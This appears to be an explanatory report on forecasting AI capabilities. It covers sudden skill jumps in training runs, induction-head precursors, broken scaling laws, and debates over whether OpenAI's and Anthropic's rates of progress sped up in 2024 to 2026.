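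The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens affect how the model processes the current one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention fairly evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the matching place in the first copy of the sequence. To test whether this change contributed to the jump, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed. They found similar results on three other simple tasks, such as continuing a numbered list.

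The researchers then used artificial tasks to study why these patterns are hard to learn. In one, the model had to work out each cell in a row from a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the models learned almost immediately. Having more heads also helped, perhaps because it made it more likely that one of them would find the right pattern. This would explain why larger models tend to learn such skills earlier, though the exact time would still depend on chance.

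The timing of the jumps also varied between examples of the same task. The score on a benchmark with a thousand questions may therefore rise smoothly even if the model suddenly learns to answer each one, because the jumps happen at different times. For this reason, methods that forecast broad benchmarks well can fail on a narrow skill. Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the explanation extends to harder tasks and larger models.

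### Why the average is a bad forecast

Suppose a run will score either 5% or 90%, and the chance of scoring 90% is 0.2. The average is $0.2\times90+0.8\times5=22\%$, a score that no run gets. As a forecast, it is 17 points too high for most runs and 68 points too low for the others. A more useful forecast gives a 20% chance of scoring about 90% and an 80% chance of scoring about 5%.

The average is especially misleading about large gains. Suppose ten developers each have a model that scores 5%, and each is training a successor with the same 20% chance of success. If a large gain means more than 30 points, a forecaster who uses the average will predict a gain of 17 points for every developer, and so no large gains. But on average two of the ten will make a large gain, and if the outcomes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

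Shrinkage can lead to the same mistake. Suppose one of these models scores 84% on a noisy test. Keeping half of its distance from the average of 22% gives a corrected score of 53%, but no model has an ability near that level. The model almost certainly belongs to the successful group, so the correction should move its score towards 90%. If only luck separates the two groups, a new model of the same size with a new seed still has a 0.2 chance of success, whatever the old model scored.

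An average score across models can hide a change completely. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while a simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had learned the correct rule and the rest the wrong one, the average would still have been 70%.

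### Forecasting the chance of success

The chance of success can change smoothly even when individual scores don't. Suppose models score 5% or 90%, as before, and the chance of success rises with size:

| Model | Chance of success | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 22% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 47.5% |
| Large | 0.8 | 73% |

A developer who trains one model of each size won't see this steady rise. The three scores have a 64% chance of jumping once, from 5% to 90%, and the jump is equally likely to come at the medium or the large model. There is also a 20% chance that at least one model will score worse than the next smaller one.

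If the developer knew the small and medium models' chances of success, the large model's would be easy to forecast, because the three chances form a straight line in log-odds (−1.39, 0 and 1.39). But estimating each chance takes many runs. Two successes in ten runs give a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%, and even ten failures in a row are compatible with a 30% chance of success. The method also doesn't work below the minimum size for a skill, because every run fails there and the success rate doesn't show where the minimum is.

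Average accuracy can also fall while the successful models improve. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to count, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the models got wider. The average among successful models rose throughout, so the fall came from a lower chance of success. A forecaster with enough runs should therefore predict separately how likely a run is to succeed and how well it will do if it succeeds.

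### How long a flat score will last

A low score shows that a model hasn't learned a skill yet, but it may be almost no help in predicting when the model will learn it. Suppose each run that hasn't learned the skill has a 5% chance of learning it in the next 1,000 steps. The chance of a jump within 10,000 steps is then $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, whether the score has been flat for 1,000 steps or 50,000.

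If some seeds never succeed, a long wait without a jump makes a later one less likely. Suppose 30% of runs can never learn the skill and the others learn it at the rate above. The chance of a jump in the first 10,000 steps is then 28%. After 20,000 steps without one, the chance for the next 10,000 falls to 18%, because the run is now more likely to be one that can never learn the skill. In both cases, the score itself looks no more promising as the jump approaches.

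Real runs may not have a constant chance of learning a skill, but the example shows why fitting a trend to a flat score is little use. Forecasters can get better evidence from how quickly other runs of the same size learned the skill. They can also get it from internal changes that precede the jump, as *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found in small models.

### Scaling laws with bends

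Even an average over very many runs can bend sharply. An ordinary scaling law can't describe such a bend, because it is a straight line on logarithmic axes once we subtract the error that no model can avoid. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several straight segments. With one bend, it is

$$y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1f}$$

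where $y$ is the error and $x$ is whatever the developer increases, such as the amount of training data. The constant $a$ is the unavoidable error and $b$ sets the height of the curve. The slope is $c_0$ before the bend and $c_0+c_1$ after it. The bend is at $d$, and a smaller $f$ makes it sharper. Each additional bend multiplies the second term by another bracket of the same form.

Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones. It extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula did so on 14% and 10%. Extrapolation is a better test than closeness of fit, since a formula with enough bends can fit almost any smooth curve. However, the data used for fitting generally included the region around a bend, so the results show that the formula can forecast performance after a bend has begun, but not that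 it can forecast a new bend.

The formula itself shows why a new bend is so hard to foresee. Far below $d$, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the curve looks like an ordinary scaling law. Suppose the bend is at 1,000 training examples and $c_1=1$. The table compares a gradual bend ($f=1$) with a sharp one ($f=0.1$), and gives the reduction in avoidable error that is due to the bend:

| Training examples | Gradual bend | Sharp bend |
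|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | Less than 0.01% |
| 500 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 90% |

A forecaster with data up to 500 examples might notice the gradual bend. The sharp bend has changed the error by only one part in 10,000 at that point, too little to detect in almost any experiment, so curves with a sharp bend at 1,000 examples, at 5,000 or nowhere would fit the data equally well.

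The problem is just as bad for curves that begin flat, which are common according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025). Here $c_0$ is zero, so the flat part determines only the sum $a+b$ and gives practically no information about where a sharp improvement will start or how large it will be.

Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this limit by training small models on four-digit addition and averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each amount of training data. The curve bent at about 415 training examples, but they needed results up to at least 720 examples to extrapolate it accurately. When they instead used noise-free points from the fitted formula, as if averaging over infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to the bend at about 415.

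This limit applies to a forecaster who has only the earlier part of the same curve, and other measurements can reveal more. Partial credit can show steady improvement in models that would otherwise score zero, and giving weak models hints or fine-tuning them on the task can make them succeed early enough to study. These methods all require someone to choose the task in advance, so they can't warn of a jump on a task nobody has thought to test.

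## Internal signs that come before a sudden gain

A model can make steady progress towards a capability while its score stays flat. In some cases researchers have found a precursor, a measurable change inside the model that comes before the capability appears. A forecaster who knows the precursor can sometimes predict a jump before the score starts to rise.

### Progress that does not change the score

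Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained small networks to predict whether three particular bits in a random string of, say, 50 bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The training data don't identify which three bits matter. Finding two of them doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The error therefore stays near 50% for most of training and then drops quickly to zero.

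In this puzzle, the largest change in any parameter since the start of training grew gradually while the error was flat. None of a million runs succeeded very early, though some would have by luck if training were searching at random for the right three bits. A run with a long flat record is therefore closer to its jump than one that has just begun, which wouldn't be true if every step had the same chance of success.

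Grokking is a similar delayed jump. A network memorises its training examples early, but only starts to answer new ones correctly after much more training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

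They worked out how the finished network did this. It turned each number into angles and added them by rotation, using five particular frequencies. They then went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only those five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. Training had three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs):

| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on the test pairs |
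|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Gradually builds the general method | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loses the memorised answers | Drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs the network was building a method that worked on any pair, but what it had memorised still interfered with its answers to new pairs. Its performance on new pairs jumped when weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters, removed what it had memorised.

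This explains the jump but doesn't forecast it. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for, and they say they could not predict when the change would come. Ordinary pretraining also differs from this experiment in the amount of data, the weight decay and how often the data is repeated. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining. Even detecting grokking in pretraining requires different measures. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that test loss measures how closely a model matches a reference answer token by token, while in many real tasks any answer with the right meaning is acceptable.

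### Induction heads

Induction heads are a better example for forecasters because they form in ordinary language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each token about the one before it.

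Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. In those with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. Before it, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower. The overall loss showed only a small bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

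One-layer models never developed induction heads, because they have no earlier layer to hold the previous-token head. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models learned to use context this way, and deeper models learned it sooner. This is good evidence of cause and effect in small models. The evidence is weaker for large models, partly because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for each.

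Other capabilities may have precursors too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models in which attention to sentence structure emerged before grammar test scores improved, and suppressing that attention delayed the improvement. But in most such findings, the researchers already knew when the capability had appeared and then looked for something that came before it.

### A forecast for thirty runs

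Howe tested whether a precursor could forecast the date of a jump. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. A run counted as having learned to copy when it had an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random sequences at two consecutive evaluations. The runs met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

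The forecasting rule raised an alarm when a first-layer head's previous-token score passed 0.10. Howe compared this rule with the slight improvement in copying that came before the jump, and with an alarm based on training loss. He chose the loss threshold in hindsight so that the loss alarm would perform as well as possible.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
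| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early copying | −0.03 | – |

The first two signals ranked the runs equally well, but the loss alarm went off when the jump was already under way, and in at least one run it was 25 steps too late. The previous-token alarm went off about 15% of the run's length before the jump.

Judging an early warning therefore requires both its correlation with when the capability appears and its lead time. An alarm that goes off at the exact moment the capability appears correlates perfectly but gives no warning. If an alarm goes off at step 100 in every run, it gives thousands of steps of warning but no information about which run will jump first. Howe originally planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, and he reports that the precursor did not beat the loss on that measure.

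At step 5,500, none of these 30 runs had learned to copy, and their early copying scores did not predict the order in which they would. The runs that had a previous-token head by then all learned within the next 1,125 steps, and the others needed at least 825. A developer could therefore have ruled out a large gain in the next 800 steps for every run without the head.

However, most of what a forecaster would want to know was the same for all 30 runs. Someone who knew only the range of 5,650 to 7,400 steps could have guessed the midpoint and been off by at most 875 steps. The precursor narrowed that 1,750-step range to a 300-step interval. Howe set the interval using 15 of the runs, and it covered all of the other 15.

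He then fixed the rule and published it before training new models to test it. The interval covered all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language of the same type. The median lead was about 1,000 steps in both tests.

### Ten false alarms out of ten

A warning is only useful if it is usually absent when no gain is coming. Howe tested this by training 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. None of them triggered the warning.

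He had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms. It didn't form because each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so looking further back than the current token helped a model only with copying.

Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made a previous-token head useful even when the text contained no repetition. He again trained ten models that could not learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. Real text is more like the trap language in this respect, since the next word nearly always depends on more than the current one.

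Neither the previous-token head nor early copying was a reliable sign alone. Early copying set off premature alarms in two of the ten runs that learned to copy. Requiring both the head and some early copying at the same evaluation gave no false alarms in either type of language. In the ten trap-language runs that learned to copy, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the jumps, a median of 1,900 steps ahead.

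This result is a little odd, because early copying didn't help predict timing in the first language. In the trap language, the previous-token head tended to form early for other reasons, so early copying probably provided most of the information about timing. If so, the useful half of the rule changed with the language, and a forecaster facing a new task wouldn't know which half to rely on.

The combined rule had no false alarms in 33 runs that could not learn to copy. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%, which would matter a lot if the capability were rare.

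### When the lead time changes

The fixed lead of about 975 steps held in the first two blind tests but failed when Howe changed how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the number of sequences used in each update) made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast of 825 to 1,125 steps would have been far too short in both cases.

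The gap was more stable as a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the jump, so

$$t_{\text{jump}}\approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

For example, if a capability were going to appear on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would go off around day 51. Howe found this rule after seeing the data, then tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. He forecast that each jump would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times as far into the run as the alarm, and all five did.

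Five runs is a very small sample, and the interval was wide enough to include nearly everything Howe had already seen. For an alarm at step 5,000, the interval would run from step 5,550 to step 6,800. Howe has no confirmed explanation for the 84%, so the figure could be different for another capability or a larger model.

Calibration also failed to transfer in Howe's grokking experiments, which covered 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Alarm thresholds fitted to one task did not work on the other. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms, but its warning collapsed when Howe altered the training procedure. The change disrupted the signals that had helped the forecaster avoid false alarms. A simpler signal still gave thousands of steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms.

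Another signal, which needed no labelled data, looked very promising at first, with a lead of 34,200 steps. But it gave false alarms in a confirmation test, and it turned out to be responding mostly to Howe's own changes to the training rather than to an approaching jump.

### Forecasting from the training settings

A developer can also estimate when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes and context lengths (the number of tokens in each sequence). They found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form is about

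$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length. Doubling the batch size means that the heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

The formula gives much more notice than a precursor, but it predicts the same time for every run with the same settings, so it could not have ranked Howe's 30 runs. Its high correlation also comes partly from the very wide range of settings, from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Over such a range, a formula can be far off for individual runs and still correlate almost perfectly. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which strongly affected the timing in Howe's experiments.

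The two methods work well together because the formula gives a rough time to start watching, and the precursor then shows which runs are early or late. The Pythia models also provide some support for the formula. Howe examined five with the same batch size and context length, and all five learned to copy by the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens.

A developer can tell from the training text whether induction heads will form at all. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on text with controlled amounts of repetition, the heads did not form if repeated pairs of tokens were too rare, or if the first token of a pair was too rarely followed by the same second token.

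### Larger models

Howe's method requires a capability named in advance and a known precursor to it. Copying has both, but most of the capabilities that worry people have no known precursor, and finding one could take years of research into how models work internally. Calibrating the alarm also requires many training runs, including some in which the model can't learn the capability. A company training one enormous model has no such runs for comparison.

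By contrast, the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues doesn't require knowing the circuit behind a task. It also forecasts further ahead than Howe's alarm, which comes when a run is 84% of the way to the jump. But it predicts how capable a model must be before the ability appears, not when a particular run will jump.

In larger models, precursors do seem to appear before the gain. In OLMo-2, an open model family, Howe found a previous-token head but no copying ability at 1 billion tokens, and both at the next checkpoint he examined, at 21 billion. This confirms that the head came first, but the copying ability could have appeared almost anywhere between those two checkpoints.

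*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked at three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. The early sign was the number of independent directions in which an attention head's output varied. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion training tokens, and the head was clearly working as an induction head by 6.3 billion. That looks like a twelvefold lead, but the only checkpoint in between was at 1.1 billion, so the true lead could have been as little as twofold.

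Xu's signal would also be hard to use as a warning. It rises for heads that later do other jobs, and he chose which induction heads to trace from the finished models. Tracking particular heads is risky too, because which heads do the copying changes during training. Only about a third of the heads involved at the start or the end were involved at both. In one model, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely stopped copying by the end.

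A precursor can also form without the capability following. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a task that requires a model to copy repeated labels, withhold a label when none is called for, and look up labels by class. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 could do all three by 630 billion training tokens. The 1-billion-parameter version could copy from the first checkpoint examined and later learned to withhold labels, but it still couldn't do the full task after 4 trillion tokens. A forecast based on the first two skills would have been wrong for the smaller model.

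Some capabilities can appear, disappear and return during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, simple sums whose example answers ran 1, 2, 3. The model could either work out the next sum or just continue the sequence with 4. It got 81% right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The swings also appeared in the probabilities it gave to the answers, so all-or-nothing scoring wasn't the cause.

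Wen and colleagues suspect that general circuits compete with simpler ones that copy patterns, and that recent training data affects which kind controls the model's answers. If so, a general circuit could be present without controlling the answers, much as in grokking, except that it can also lose control after gaining it. For a capability like this, it makes more sense to forecast the chance that the model will show it at a given checkpoint than the date when it will first appear.

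## When the trend of the leading models changes

Suppose the best score on some index has been rising by 5 points per release, with a release every six months, and then a new model gains 10. The extra 5 points could be luck, a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and each leads to different gains later:

| Explanation | Latest gain | Next gain | Gain after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky measurement | 10 | 0 | 5 |
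| Jump | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Trend break | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A jump adds to one gain, while a trend break (a lasting change in the rate of improvement) adds to every later gain too. Only later releases can separate the three. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.2. After one more release, the scores expected from a jump and from a break differ by only 5 points. After two, they differ by 10, which is usually enough to tell a jump from a break, but by then a year has passed.

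A speed-up can also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this could happen with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers used to spend much less computing power on this training than on pretraining, so they could scale it up very fast until it caught up. The speed-up would look exactly like a trend break until it ended. If it ended when the training caught up, time horizons would be less than a year ahead of the old trend and would then grow at the old rate.

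### Testing for a break

A line with a bend in it always fits past scores at least as well as a straight line. As a commenter objects in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one could use the extra constant just to match the last score perfectly. A fairer test makes each curve predict scores it hasn't seen:

1. Fit every candidate curve to the scores available up to some date.
2. Predict the scores of models released after that date, and record the errors.
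3. Add the next release to the data and repeat.
4. Compare the curves' average errors.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. The researchers compared eight curves. Three were a straight line, a line that can bend once, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five accelerate smoothly, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers judged the curves mainly by their error on models released up to six months after the cut-off.

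Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the two separate lines did best across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence about its shape. On each measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and they imply different future gains. If yearly gains rose from 8 points to 16 because of a single break, next year's gain should be 16 again, but if gains double every year, it should be 32. The two separate lines also couldn't have predicted the speed-up, because the line for reasoning models can't be fitted until those models exist.

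On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy, so progress on, say, legal advice may not have sped up as much.

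The date and size of the break are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for the best ECI score, which then grew 90% faster, and in October 2024 for the time horizon, which then grew 40% faster. OpenAI didn't release the full version of o1 until December 2024, so either the dates are a few months off or something else had already sped up progress. One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected reinforcement learning had contributed.

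METR noticed early on that the growth of time horizons might be speeding up, but the evidence came from only six models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, later models confirmed the speed-up, and horizons now double about every 3.5 months instead of every 7. This is a bigger change than Epoch AI's 40% speed-up, which would shorten a doubling time of 7 months only to 5.

One more model does little to settle which doubling time is right. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025. With doubling times of 7, 5 and 3.5 months, the horizon six months later would be 5.4, 6.9 and 9.8 hours, respectively. METR's interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, contains all three values.

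Estimates of the trend are steadier than estimates for single models. When ErnestScribbler varied how METR's task lengths were calculated, doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. METR might have introduced such an error by recruiting stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

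### OpenAI's loss record

The trend in pretraining loss changed about two years after the trends in the capability measures. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed set of code. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months after the change, loss would be 0.10 lower on the new trend than on the old one, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

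The choice of slope matters just as much for the coming year. The model with which OpenAI began to get major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76. Starting from there:

| Assumed trend | Fall per year | Loss after a year | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 0.74 | 48% |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | About 0.06 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.60 | 55% |

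In OpenAI's essay, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would reach that loss in five to six months at the new rate, compared with about three years or more at the old rate.

The new rate can't last indefinitely, because loss has a floor. If the floor were at 0.65, a straight line at the new slope would reach it in under nine months. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he also expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in intelligence. A slower fall in loss would therefore not necessarily mean slower gains in capability.

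Loss also fell unevenly under the old trend. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely moved. thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the record started with GPT-4, the old slope would be flatter, and the new slope would be more than 7.1 times as steep as the old one. The yearly falls are therefore more useful to a forecaster than their ratio.

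Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published losses account for the switch. If they don't, longer tokens could have hidden some of the progress in 2024, but a switch in 2024 can't explain a drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small. Training on more code would also reduce loss on a codebase without improving the model as much at everything else.

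A second developer has reached a similar loss on the same text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Microsoft describes as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This makes a quirk of OpenAI's models a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the text.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would have left out the most important change, which was that the model at about 0.76 started solving important open mathematical problems. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year by then. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which capabilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. We can't infer that 0.76 is a threshold for mathematics because, as thezvi objects, nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, including their later training.

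### Same loss, different capability

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, published on 4 December 2026, compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
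| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

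A forecaster watching only loss would have missed the speed-up of 2024. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two capability indices, ECI and MCI, stayed on theirs.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation that METR's researchers proposed on 5 December for the gap between loss and capability results. They proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as written-out reasoning. Capability tests measure this ability, but loss doesn't, because it scores one prediction at a time.

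A break could appear in loss alone if the source of the capability gains changed. Suppose a developer's models gained 15 points in one year entirely by making better use of long answers. The next year, they gained 10 points from better pretraining and 5 from better use of long answers. Loss would start falling, while the yearly gain in capability stayed at 15 points. METR offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Testing it would require scores for the same models with different limits on answer length.

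### Anthropic's models since October 2025

METR staff also spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, including scores for three unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also used interviews and other internal data to reach its overall judgement that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

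Much of the argument is about whether this was partly a jump. Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored far above the old trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in speed. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

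A jump and a faster trend can also occur together, as in Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord argues that large training runs usually bring a one-off improvement, and that after allowing for one, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and got a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times when the new slope started ten weeks later.

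METR's recent slope is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. Using 15 as the baseline for all three, the forecasts for next year are roughly:

| Reading of the record | Change in slope | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting change | 1 | 15 points |
| Ord: jump and a faster trend | 1.4 | 21 points |
| dprkay: jump and a faster trend | 1.63 | 25 points |
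| METR: faster trend without a jump | 1.9 | 29 points |

Allowing for a jump therefore lowers the forecast by 4 to 8 points but still leaves it well above the old trend. METR's interval for the change in slope corresponds to gains of 23 to 43 points, a range wider than that difference.

That uncertainty matters because Anthropic has promised extra safety measures once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but this estimate is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 2. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has passed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

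### AI research, backlogs or measurement

According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which fits that explanation. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under human supervision. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and many used far less.

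Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Part of the public evidence is self-reported. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Capability was improving only about twice as fast, so either they overestimated the effect or most of the extra productivity went into work that did little to improve the models.

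A rival explanation is that Anthropic began reasoning training later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing developers on ECI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't yet good enough, so nostalgebraist sees little reason to credit them with Anthropic's similar one.

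One developer can double its speed while the field's best score keeps rising at nearly the same rate. Suppose OpenAI goes from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic from 9 to 18 in late 2025. The best score in the field rises by 16 points a year while OpenAI leads, and by 18 once Anthropic takes over. Each developer has doubled its speed, but the field's trend has had only one obvious break.

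METR partly agrees with this view. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It also lists an unusually low growth rate before October 2025 as a reason it might be overestimating the speed-up. If Anthropic was slow to adopt reasoning training, that would explain its low earlier rate.

OpenAI's break in loss probably has a different cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could apply all that research together in a few progressively larger training runs, using compute it already had. OpenAI broadly agrees, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and only in smaller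 part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

These explanations lead to different forecasts, even where they fit the past equally well:

| Main cause | What should happen to the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research on better AI | It keeps rising |
| Reasoning training came late to Anthropic | It stays near the new level |
| A backlog at OpenAI | It falls once OpenAI has used the backlog up |
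| One much larger model at Anthropic | It falls most of the way back to the old level |

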